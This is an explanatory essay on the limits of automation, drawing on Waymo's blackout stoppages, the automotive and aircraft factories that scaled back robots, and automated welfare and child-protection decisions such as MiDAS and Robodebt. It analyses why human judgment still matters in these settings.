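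In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals had failed by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for remote help began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers took longer than usual. Some cars sat at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back to depots. The filing doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed.

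Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the state defines as stops of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. That is about two per car, though some later accounts gave the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Over 96 percent of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, which in some cases was parked out of the way of traffic.

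Waymo cautions that the 1,593 stops don't measure its effect on traffic. They include stops caused by congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour, and the company can't always tell whether the car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made most of the crossings without one.

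The 96 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove off counts as a success. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but the filing doesn't include this. Waymo also declined to tell city supervisors at a hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. A third was blocking the way when firefighters arrived at the burning substation at 2.20 pm, well before the surge in requests.

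Waymo's hotline for first responders was supposed to help clear cars that were waiting for help. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one caller stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

The city warns that its staff did not keep these records to evaluate driverless cars, and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the outage's. It also believes staff left many incidents unreported because they were busy with the emergency. The records can't show how much worse Waymo made the evening overall, but the delays to the ambulance and firefighters are specific and serious.

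### Why the queue grew

Remote help that is ample on most days can fall far short within minutes, as the following example shows. It uses invented numbers because Waymo has not published the real ones. Suppose *N* cars share *c* agents, each answer takes *s* minutes, and a car drives for *Z* minutes after an answer before it needs another. A car that needs help stops until an agent answers.

On an ordinary day there are 400 cars and 20 agents. Each car sends about one request an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute to answer. The agents receive between six and seven requests a minute and could handle 20, so they are busy about a third of the time and cars hardly ever have to wait.

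Then the power fails, and each car meets another dark signal after two minutes of driving. Every agent is now busy all the time, and together they give *c*/*s* answers a minute. If the wait is *W* minutes, each car goes through a cycle of driving, waiting and getting an answer that lasts *Z* + *W* + *s* minutes, so the fleet sends *N*/(*Z* + *W* + *s*) requests a minute. Once the queue has settled, the two rates must be equal, which gives:

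*W* = *Ns*/*c* − *Z* − *s*

With *N* = 400 cars, *c* = 20 agents, *s* = 1 minute per answer and *Z* = 2 minutes of driving between requests, the wait is 20 − 2 − 1 = 17 minutes. At any moment about 40 cars are driving, 20 are getting an answer and 340 are stopped in the road waiting for one. The company would need about 133 agents to keep up, more than six times as many as it has.

The wait depends heavily on how long each answer takes. If agents needed only 15 seconds, it would be under three minutes. But the example leaves out cars that block one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith points to pictures of the blackout in which some robotaxis blocked others. Answering the car at the back of such a line doesn't help until somebody releases the car in front. Smith suggests that companies may handle each car as an independent case when they need to treat the jam as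 a whole.

A company can have too few agents for a blackout and see little sign of it on ordinary days. If the fleet in the example doubled to 800 cars with the same 20 agents, the agents would be busy about two-thirds of the time and cars would still get help almost at once. A manager could reasonably see this as greater efficiency. But in a blackout, the wait would rise from 17 minutes to 37. Waymo has told Markey that it plans staffing from expected mileage and from records of requests by city and time of day. Such forecasts work when cars run into problems independently, but a blackout causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once, like the disasters that overwhelmed the dial exchanges in Fitts's report.

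Human drivers also get stuck in blackouts, and some cross dark junctions dangerously. But 400 drivers can each judge a junction for themselves, without waiting for an agent to become free.

### What has changed since

The formula also shows that a company can reduce the problem by hiring more agents, shortening the answers, taking cars off the road or making the cars ask less often. Waymo has concentrated on the last. Its staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. An alert now warns the company when questions about dead signals suddenly increase, so it can act before the queue grows. SFCTA reports that Waymo also described more training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available taxis if necessary.

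These are sensible corrections for another power cut, but they depend on the company recognising the event and the software managing with fewer answers, which may not happen in a different kind of emergency. San Francisco's officials are particularly worried about earthquakes, which could start fires and damage roads while people are trying to leave. Smith adds that a failure of the wireless networks would cut the cars off from remote help. Waymo says its cars can still drive to a suitable place and pull over if they lose the connection, but after an earthquake many of them might need to do this on the same few open roads.

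The number of cars has also grown. Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and by November it had 4,488 cars, about 50% more than in February. At the March hearing, Waymo would not tell the supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would add enough capacity to answer faster. The city has asked the state to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow, and to test those plans in exercises with local agencies.

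## Factories that automated too much

Robots took over most of the welding and painting in car plants decades ago. General Motors, Tesla and Boeing each tried to automate a good deal of assembly as well, and each later gave some of that work back to people. They did so even though a factory should be easier to automate than a city street, since its owner chooses the layout, orders the parts and decides what comes down the line next.

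### Why assembly is hard to automate

Parts that look identical usually differ a little. Jason Clark, the Boeing vice president who ran 777 production, explained in The Daily Herald's *Boeing's automated 777 production system is back on track* that a robot needs every part to look the same and be in the same position. His team learned how much the old method had depended on mechanics adjusting as they worked. When a panel arrives slightly askew, a mechanic sees it and drills in the right place, but a robot without a sensor for this drills where its program specifies, which is now the wrong place.

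Flexible materials are harder for robots to handle than rigid ones, because they change shape when gripped. Tesla built a machine to lay fibreglass mats on top of its battery packs, using cameras to find each mat. Elon Musk, the chief executive, called it "flufferbot" and told investors it had been incredibly difficult to make work. "Human hands are way better at doing that," he said, according to Fortune (2018).

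When a product changes, a worker can often learn the new model from a demonstration, while a robot may need new grippers, fixtures and programs. The MIT Industrial Performance Center (2023) calls the usual result "zero-sum automation", in which a company gains productivity but loses about as much flexibility.

The last difficulty is that stoppages spread. Suppose a line has 50 stations with no extra parts waiting between them, so that when one stops they all stop. If each station runs 99 percent of the time and they break down independently, the whole line runs about 60 percent of the time (0.99^50). At 99.9 percent each, it runs about 95 percent of the time.

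| Machines that must all work | Each runs 99% | Each runs 99.9% | Each runs 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |

The calculated running time is slightly too low, because the calculation includes breakdowns at stations while the line is already stopped. If stations can fail only while working, 50 stations at 99 percent run together about 66 percent of the time. Engineers can also keep a small stock of part-finished work between stations, so that one can continue while its neighbour is repaired, though this takes up space and costs money.

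People help by preventing a fault from becoming a stoppage. A worker who frees a jammed bracket in five seconds keeps the other 49 stations running. If a worker at each station could clear half the faults this way, the line would run about 78 percent of the time instead of 60 percent.

### General Motors in the 1980s

General Motors (GM) had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by the end of the decade, according to Assembly Magazine. Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* describes how GM's chief executive, Roger Smith, came back from a visit to a Toyota factory convinced that GM had to automate to compete. Between 1980 and 1985, the company spent over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation. Helper and Henderson (2014) note that this was more than Toyota and Honda were worth together.

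The showpiece was a luxury-car plant on the border of Detroit and Hamtramck. When the plant opened, the Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985) reported that it would eventually have 260 robots and 4,500 workers, and make 60 cars an hour. The account of what happened next comes mostly from a book by the automotive analyst Maryann Keller, as summarised in IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (1991). Robots meant to paint cars painted each other. Lines stood still for hours while technicians looked for software faults, and computers sent wrong instructions, so body parts were put on the wrong cars.

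The new plants didn't even save labour. By November 1986, two of GM's newest, one of them in Detroit, employed substantially more people and were less productive than many of its American rivals' older factories, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*. Smith conceded that "the software has been a problem". GM had also planned to build its next family cars without a conventional assembly line, with computer-guided carriers moving each body between independent work stations. This would have helped keep stoppages from spreading, because a car with a problem could wait without holding up the rest. But the carriers and computers were not ready in time, and GM went back to a conventional line.

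Meanwhile GM had a much better plant with much less technology. NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California, reopened a factory that GM had closed two years earlier. The old plant had been among GM's least productive, and absenteeism had often exceeded 20 percent. Toyota took charge of production and rehired former GM Fremont employees, who made up 99 percent of the assembly workers. Helper and Henderson report that NUMMI reached productivity and quality comparable with Toyota's plants in Japan.

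That comparison is unusually informative because so many of the workers were the same, but it doesn't isolate the effect of automation, since Toyota also changed the management, the training and the car. NUMMI shows only that a plant could become excellent without many robots.

At Hamtramck, the plant manager recalled that simply removing the "unproved and misapplied technology" had improved production. IndustryWeek credits the employees with cutting faults per car by 73 percent and raising productivity by 65 percent between 1986 and 1991. These were the plant's own figures in a profile for an award, and 1986 was a chaotic year, so almost any competent repair would have looked impressive.

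But GM kept its robots. By 2001 Hamtramck had more than 1,100 of them, four times the number planned in 1985. According to the plant manager's figures in Automotive Design & Production's *GM Detroit-Hamtramck*, each car took 43.1 hours of work in 1999 and 30.4 in the first nine months of 2001. He attributed the gain to involving workers, error-proofing and better maintenance, among other things. Evidently a plant with many robots could improve quickly. In 1986 GM had lacked equipment that worked and people in a position to correct it.

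### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla designed its Model 3 for heavily automated production and aimed to make 5,000 a week, but it built only 260 in the whole third quarter of 2017 (Fortune, 2018). In April 2018, Elon Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake", that the mistake was his, and that "humans are underrated".

In a quarterly letter to shareholders, Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly" in parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials, and two steps of general assembly, where components go into a painted body. The company replaced some of this automation with manual or partly automated work. It also removed a network of conveyor belts that Musk called "crazy, complex" in Business Standard's *Humans are underrated, excessive automation at Tesla my mistake* (2018). Production reached 2,270 cars in the best week of April,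 less than half the target.

General assembly was then at risk of becoming the new bottleneck. According to Tesla's second-quarter letter (2018), the main line relied on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring components to the cars. The lifters broke down too often and stood too close together. If a line needs 300 lifters and each works 99.9 percent of the time, at least one will be out of order about a quarter of the time. Tesla didn't publish the lifters' actual failure rate.

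Tesla responded by quickly building a second general assembly line in a large tent, with a layout like that of the more conventional line for its older models. With both lines running, the company reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June and repeated that rate several times in July.

The two lines made the same car for the same company at the same time, which makes the comparison unusually fair. Tesla reported that cost and quality on the simpler line were "roughly equal" to those on the automated one. It gave no figures for hours, defects or cost per car, and no outsider checked the claim. If it is right, the extra automation had by that point delayed production without improving cost or quality. The automated line was still new, though, and was about to reach 5,000 cars a week by itself.

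Tesla described the manual work as temporary and called its automation "very successful" in most of the process, including body welding and the production of drive units. It expected the additional labour to reduce its profit margin slightly. The battery module line had been the main bottleneck for months, but by early May one fully automated zone of it was producing enough for 3,000 cars a week, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018). Tesla's retreat from automation in two steps of general assembly doesn't support the broader claim made by Max Warburton, an analyst who had predicted the trouble. "Automation in final assembly doesn't work," he wrote, citing failed attempts at Volkswagen and GM.

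### Boeing's fuselage robots

Mechanics used to join the body panels of Boeing's 777 airliner with hand-held tools, while huge fixed frames held the panels in place. In 2015 Boeing introduced robots to drill the holes and install about 50,000 of the fasteners, according to Boeing's *777 Quality Information*. The company wanted fewer injuries, better quality, and a production line it could rearrange for the 777's larger successor.

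Dominic Gates of the Seattle Times was the first journalist to see the system, in 2016. *Boeing's struggle with 777 assembly robots adds to Everett production snarl* describes how it worked. Mechanics lined up the panels on a wheeled cradle and tacked them together, and the cradle then rolled to a cell with four robots. These worked in pairs, one outside the fuselage and one inside. The outside robot drilled a hole and pushed in a rivet while the inside robot flattened the other end. Thousands of times, each pair had to line up at exactly the same point on opposite sides of a curved metal skin.

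The robots often failed to work as intended. On one sharply curved area, engineers noticed the imprecise work only after the robots had installed several hundred rivets, all of which had to be removed. Mechanics told Gates that fuselage sections were arriving with hundreds of unfinished jobs, and that they were working long hours with two days off a month. In another incident, the robots scored a panel so badly that Boeing had to replace it. Somebody had changed the software slightly and run the equipment without simulating the change. Clark called this an operator's error, but a mechanic using a hand drill could not have made it.

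Clark denied that the robots were the main cause of the backlog. He blamed suppliers, one of which had been on strike for nearly six weeks, and pointed out that the robots had built only 20 fuselage sections. His defence is reasonable, because the robots were then building one section for every second aircraft. By early 2017, he reported that drilling was starting on schedule, whereas positioning the panels had once taken up to two days. He also reported that work in the new building needed about a tenth as many repairs for accidental damage as work on the old line. The repair figure was Boeing's own, and Clark acknowledged that most of the work in the building was still manual.

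Even so, Boeing gave up on the robots for the front and rear sections in 2019. It replaced them with flex tracks, flexible rails that mechanics attach to the fuselage. A computer-controlled drill runs along the rail to make the holes, and mechanics insert the fasteners by hand. A Boeing spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line* (2019) that this was more reliable and required "less work by hand and less rework" than the robots had. Manual work fell even though people now inserted the fasteners, presumably because mechanics no longer had to correct the work the robots had left. The company planned no change in total staffing.

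Boeing has given no figures for rework or hours under either method. Before the switch, it had replaced some of the rivets with easier fasteners, which would have helped any method, including the robots. It kept robots on the middle section of the fuselage, where they didn't have to work in pairs. When Gates visited, that section used only two-part fasteners, so a single robot worked outside and mechanics fitted the collars inside.

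### Stopping the line at Toyota

Clark told Gates that unfinished work at Boeing moved on with the aircraft: "No matter what, the production system moves." This kept deliveries on time, but it left each problem to workers later in production, who had less room to fix it and had not seen how it started.

Under a principle Toyota calls *jidoka*, a machine stops itself when it detects an abnormality, and any worker on the line can stop production too. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's description of how this works. A worker who notices something wrong pulls a rope or pushes a button, which lights a numbered lamp on a large signboard, the *andon*, and calls the supervisor. The line continues to the next "fixed position", the end of the current stretch of work, and stops there unless the supervisor has solved the problem and cancelled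 the stop.

Because of that delay, a worker who pulls the rope for no good reason usually just makes a supervisor walk a short distance, rather than idling everyone in the factory. Toyota can therefore give hundreds of people the power to stop the factory and encourage them to pull the rope whenever they are in doubt. A missed defect, by contrast, might end up under a dashboard, where it would take hours to reach.

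Machines that stop themselves also don't need people to watch them. Toyota UK's *Jidoka* explains that this frees operators for work that uses their skill and judgement. Toyota has also kept some manual work. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that workers at its oldest plant were hammering crankshafts into shape by hand. Mitsuru Kawai, a senior manager, had ordered this because he believed that people could not improve a process they had never carried out. By Toyota's account, which is the only one that exists, what the workers learned helped it cut waste from crankshaft production by about 10 percent and drastically shorten the automated line.

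Independent figures for the system as a whole come from John Krafcik, a researcher at MIT, who in 1986 compared Toyota's Takaoka plant with GM's in Framingham, Massachusetts, and with the Fremont plant before and after Toyota took it over. He corrected for differences between the plants to compare the time each needed for the same tasks (MacDuffie and Pil 2012). Framingham needed 31 hours per car, against 16 at Takaoka, and had 130 assembly defects per 100 cars, against 45 at Takaoka.

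The study later grew to 70 plants in 16 countries, and those organised around skilled, flexible workers generally did better. This counts against Smith's belief that GM could gain Toyota's advantage by buying robots. It doesn't prove that the rope caused the difference, because well-managed companies may be good at many things, and Takaoka also had plenty of machines.

### What a company loses with its workers

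Assembly workers fit parts, and over time they also notice problems, such as a bolt that is awkward to reach or parts from Tuesday's delivery that never quite fit. A robot can take over the fitting, but these problems will go unnoticed unless it records the right things and somebody studies them. At Hamtramck, GM showed its assemblers two new Cadillac designs early and made almost 300 changes as a result.

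Improvements found by workers can matter more than the initial saving from automation. Suppose an automated line makes a part for 5 percent less than a staffed one, but its cost then stays the same, while the people on the staffed line find ways to reduce theirs by 2 percent a year. The staffed line is cheaper by the third year. The automated line's cost may fall too, because engineers also improve robots, and Clark pointed out that once Boeing had programmed a mistake out of a robot, the robot could not make it again. A company has to ask who will find the improvements after the workers have gone, and whether they will be close enough to the work to see them.

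The saving from removing people is also often smaller than it looks. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for machines that are just good enough for a company to adopt, and that displace workers while raising productivity very little. Automated telephone service is one of their examples. Their 2019 article *Automation and New Tasks* describes two opposing effects of automation on the demand for labour. Automation reduces demand by taking tasks away from workers, but it also lowers costs, which lets companies expand and hire people for other tasks. The second effect may make up for the first, but only if the machine raises productivity enough.

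If a task makes up a share *a* of a product's cost, and a machine does it for a fraction *m* of what the workers cost, the total cost falls by the fraction *a*(1 − *m*). Tesla put general assembly at about 3 percent of the cost of a Model 3, excluding components. A machine that did all of it for 10 percent less would make the car 0.3 percent cheaper, and one that did it for nothing would save only 3 percent. At GM, direct labour was about 10 percent of total costs, even with pensions and health care included, while bought-in parts were 70 percent. A few weeks of lost production can be very expensive compared with savings of this size.

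GM's 1986 plants were worse than "so-so automation", since they needed more workers as well as more capital. Tesla's two assembly lines are a better example of it, if their costs really were about equal.

### Where machines are plainly better

None of the three companies went back to welding or painting car bodies, or drilling every rivet hole, by hand. After its retreat, Tesla still described its stamping, welding, painting and battery assembly as highly automated. Machines suit this work because it repeats the same movement many thousands of times on a rigid object whose position the factory controls. The work is also often bad for people. Paint fumes are harmful, and Tesla reported that automating seat and wheel installation had made the work safer. In a chip factory, people shed particles that can ruin a circuit. The silicon wafers travel in sealed containers on overhead rails, and technicians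 mostly look after the equipment.

A few plants run with almost nobody on the floor. Since 2001, the Japanese company Fanuc has had robots building other robots for up to 30 days at a stretch without supervision. The Chinese company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 that it says can make ten million phones a year, with its "key processes" fully automated. People may still work on the other processes, and engineers still maintain the machines. These factories make compact products in large numbers, and their owners can redesign a product to suit the robots. They show that an almost unstaffed factory is possible, which GM did not achieve, but cars are harder to automate because they have far more parts, many of them soft or awkward to reach.

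Humanoid robots are meant to fit into factories built for people. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported on an 11-month trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its robot worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays, moving sheet-metal parts from a rack to a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. It loaded more than 90,000 parts for 30,000 cars in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 parts an hour. These numbers come from Figure itself and cover a single task in a plant with about 11,000 employees.

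In 2026 GM installed about 50 robot arms to help attach components on the assembly line at Factory Zero in Detroit, the former Hamtramck plant where robots once painted each other. Weber's *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City* (2026) describes them as collaborative robots, which are made to work beside people. The union was angry because 1,300 workers were still out of work after a supposedly temporary layoff in March, according to Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026). The robots can't account for most of those jobs, since each would have had to replace 26 people. *No, 50 Robots Didn't Replace 1,000 GM Workers* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours automation, attributes the layoffs to weak demand for electric vehicles, which is much more plausible.

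Newer robots have overcome several of the older failures. Cameras and better software let them find a rigid part that is slightly out of place, which many robots couldn't do in the 1980s and Boeing's still had trouble with in 2016. Engineers can test a new program in simulation before using it on a car or an aircraft. Robots are also getting better at handling soft materials. Several companies have shown robots folding laundry, which is at least as hard as laying a fibreglass mat, but a demonstration doesn't show how often the robot would hold up a production line.

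Reliability over a whole line is the hardest of the old problems to escape, because it falls with every machine a company adds. Figure's target at BMW was to place more than 99 percent of parts correctly in each shift. That is good enough for one station with a person nearby to straighten the occasional part. But if 50 stations in a row each made one mistake in a hundred, about four cars in ten would reach the end with at least one mistake for someone to fix.

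## Benefit and child-protection decisions with and without a caseworker

People's circumstances vary, as parts do in a factory, and a government form or database records them only partly. A caseworker can ask about the rest. The closest thing to a direct test of whether this helps comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault gave staff the wrong risk score for some families.

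### The hotline with the wrong scores

Hotline workers decide whether a call about a child justifies an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condensed hundreds of facts from public records into a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model predicted whether the authorities would later remove the child from home, and another predicted whether somebody would call about the child again. The screen showed the highest score for any child in the call. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled an investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without investigating.

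The fault made some database queries return zeros, which could make a family's long history look shorter. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the inputs afterwards to find the scores staff should have seen, then compared them with the scores displayed. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. A worker who followed the screen blindly would have acted on the rest as if they were correct too.

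| Calls after the tool arrived | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls in the study | About 45% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, all others | About 30% |
| Labelled mandatory on screen | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory only because of an error | 57% |

Staff were good at catching scores that were too low. They investigated the highest-risk calls about as often when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct. They were less good at catching scores that were too high, rejecting 43 percent of the mistaken "mandatory" labels but also up to a third of the correct ones. Some of those rejections may have been sensible, since workers also had to consider what the caller said and whether anyone had investigated the family recently.

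The workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. They had also learned the job before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, and they don't know whether people hired later would do as well. The staff apparently corrected individual cases without discovering the fault they had in common.

The study examined past decisions, and the errors weren't assigned at random. Families whose scores were too low probably had more history than other families with the same displayed score. The workers may have doubted the score, or judged the call on its merits and given the score little attention. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it isn't necessarily right.

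The one partly independent check supports the hotline workers' choices, but only for families that somebody visited. In the 11–15 band, social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan went much further in October 2013 and let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had committed unemployment fraud. The 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the United States District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the process. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer arrived within 10 days, or 14 by post, it recorded deliberate fraud. It also recorded deliberate fraud if the claimant ticked certain answers, even if she also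 indicated that she hadn't meant to mislead anyone. MiDAS could not establish intent. The state charged a penalty of two to four times the overpayment and collected it from tax refunds and wages.

Some claimants said they never saw the questionnaire, because it went to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. Others had innocent explanations. Northern Express (2025) describes a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment and reported that as her weekly income, while the employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures didn't match, and it took her a year and a half to clear her name.

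MiDAS also created mismatches by itself. An earlier opinion in the same litigation, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, explains that the system used an "income-spreading" formula, which divided a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. One notice stated that a claimant had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, but the identical figures suggest that nobody had checked what she earned in any particular week.

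The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

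These error rates are for accusations of fraud. In most of the reversed cases, according to the agency, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat.

Investigators may not be the reason the error rate was half as high in their cases, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. For example, the computer could close a case by itself when a claimant didn't reply, while cases that reached an investigator may have contained more evidence. Human involvement could also be slight. The court records include cases that an employee opened and the software then moved from "pending" to "closed" within seconds. Employees who made the decision themselves used the same rules as the software, including the rule that treated a claimant's failure to reply as fraud.

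The fraud findings made with staff involvement also relied on averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had disallowed by the time of the review. Halfway through reviewing these cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72 percent of its reversals to the averaging (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't, so it probably also cleared some people who had committed fraud. Another 15 percent of the reversals came from contacting the claimant and learning something new.

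The 44 percent is therefore largely the error rate of people applying the machine's rules. Michigan has no comparable figure for investigators who were free to use their own judgement.

A consultancy, CSG, had advised the agency to let the software recommend a decision and an examiner make it, with a manager approving any departure from the recommendation. But CSG had also proposed averaging earnings when better information was missing, and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh. Given how many findings the agency later reversed, that reluctance was probably a useful safeguard. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified.

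### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same averaging error with several years of benefit payments. It began with pilots in 2015 and ran for about four years. The Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the overview from the royal commission that investigated the scheme.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a full year. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared each share with what the person had declared. If the person didn't explain the difference, the software raised a debt and could add a 10 percent penalty.

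Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 from July to December, or A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights, correctly declaring that she is earning nothing. Her employer reported her period of work only as the full financial year. The software divides A$13,000 by 26 and records her as earning A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work.

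For simplicity, assume that a claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$500 a fortnight would then reduce her benefit by A$200. Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates an overpayment of A$2,600, and the penalty raises it to A$2,860, although she owes nothing. If the employer had reported the actual dates of her job, the same division would have given the right answer.

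Averaging works for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits move in and out of work. The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. The summary doesn't give the size of the differences, and some may have been small.

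Officials had been comparing the same tax and benefit records for years, but compliance officers had investigated mismatches before raising debts. The officers took about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide details. They used averaging only occasionally, and often the person agreed that it matched what she had earned.

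Robodebt removed that check from most cases and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes five years later. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Department staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. From September 2016 the scheme sent 20,000 letters a week, matching the number of cases officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had processed.

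### What happened to the warnings

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing. Riotact (2023) quoted a former employee who recalled that colleagues at one service centre had considered averaging illegal and unfair "from day one". The Canberra Times reported that several public servants told the commission nobody had taken their concerns seriously.

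Senior officials removed any mention of averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet, and the proposal stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading another department while the proposal was being prepared, and the other by misleading the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and let it continue. It cleared four other people.

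Members of an appeals tribunal also ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected the cases they heard but kept averaging other people's income. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The government later agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts of A$1.75 billion.

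People chose Robodebt's rule, hid its weakness and defended it for years, while the software did the division it was designed to do. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence that people are generally wiser than software. The narrower case for caseworkers rests on what an officer could have done with a single file.

### What the caseworker adds

An officer could have asked the woman in the example when she had worked, and her answer would have shown that she owed nothing. Better arithmetic in the software would not have supplied this ordinary piece of private information. A better program could have asked her too, but someone would have had to realise that the dates mattered, and she would have had to receive the message and understand it. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact.

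An officer can also question a result that looks wrong, such as thirteen identical weekly wages for someone with irregular shifts, or a large debt for someone whose file shows she was out of work. MiDAS and Robodebt counted a failure to reply as confirmation, whereas an officer might have noticed a returned letter and tried another address.

A caseworker who finds one error may prevent thousands more, but only if someone who can change the rule learns of it. A slow manual process limits the damage in the meantime. A mistake that goes unnoticed for a month affects fewer than 2,000 people if the system handles 20,000 cases a year, but more than 80,000 if it handles 20,000 a week.

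The evidence that caseworkers stop repeated errors is weaker than the evidence that they correct single cases. The hotline staff didn't identify the software fault, Michigan's investigators applied the faulty rule themselves, and Australian staff objected without effect. They had no equivalent of the rope a Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line. Two recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address this problem by calling for genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programmes and for managers to review and respond to what staff report.

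### Caseworkers who disagree with one another

Caseworkers also make mistakes that a consistent rule would avoid. Before Allegheny County had its tool, hotline workers investigated 58 percent of the calls that the correct score would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71 percent of such calls, although the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45 percent. The share of investigations that led to a new offer of services rose from 18 to 21 percent. The score seems to have helped staff choose which calls to investigate, even though it was sometimes wrong.

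Discretion also leaves room for prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which bail judges departed from recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was black. They found no such widening of the racial gap at the hotline. After the hotline began using the tool, investigations became slightly less common for black children and slightly more common for white children.

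In a field experiment, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomly varied whether American child-protection workers could see an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. When workers could see the score, children had fewer hospital visits for injuries, and racial disparities in contact with child-protection services narrowed. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But people made the decisions in both groups, so the experiment didn't test the effect of removing caseworkers, as Robodebt did.

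An agency that lets staff keep some discretion has to decide how much. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) treat this as a rationing problem in *Budgeting Discretion*. Their model is based on services for homeless people, where a standard rule gives a scarce place to the household in greatest need. A caseworker may see that another household would benefit more, but she has a limited number of overrides. Under the model, she should use one when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving it for later.

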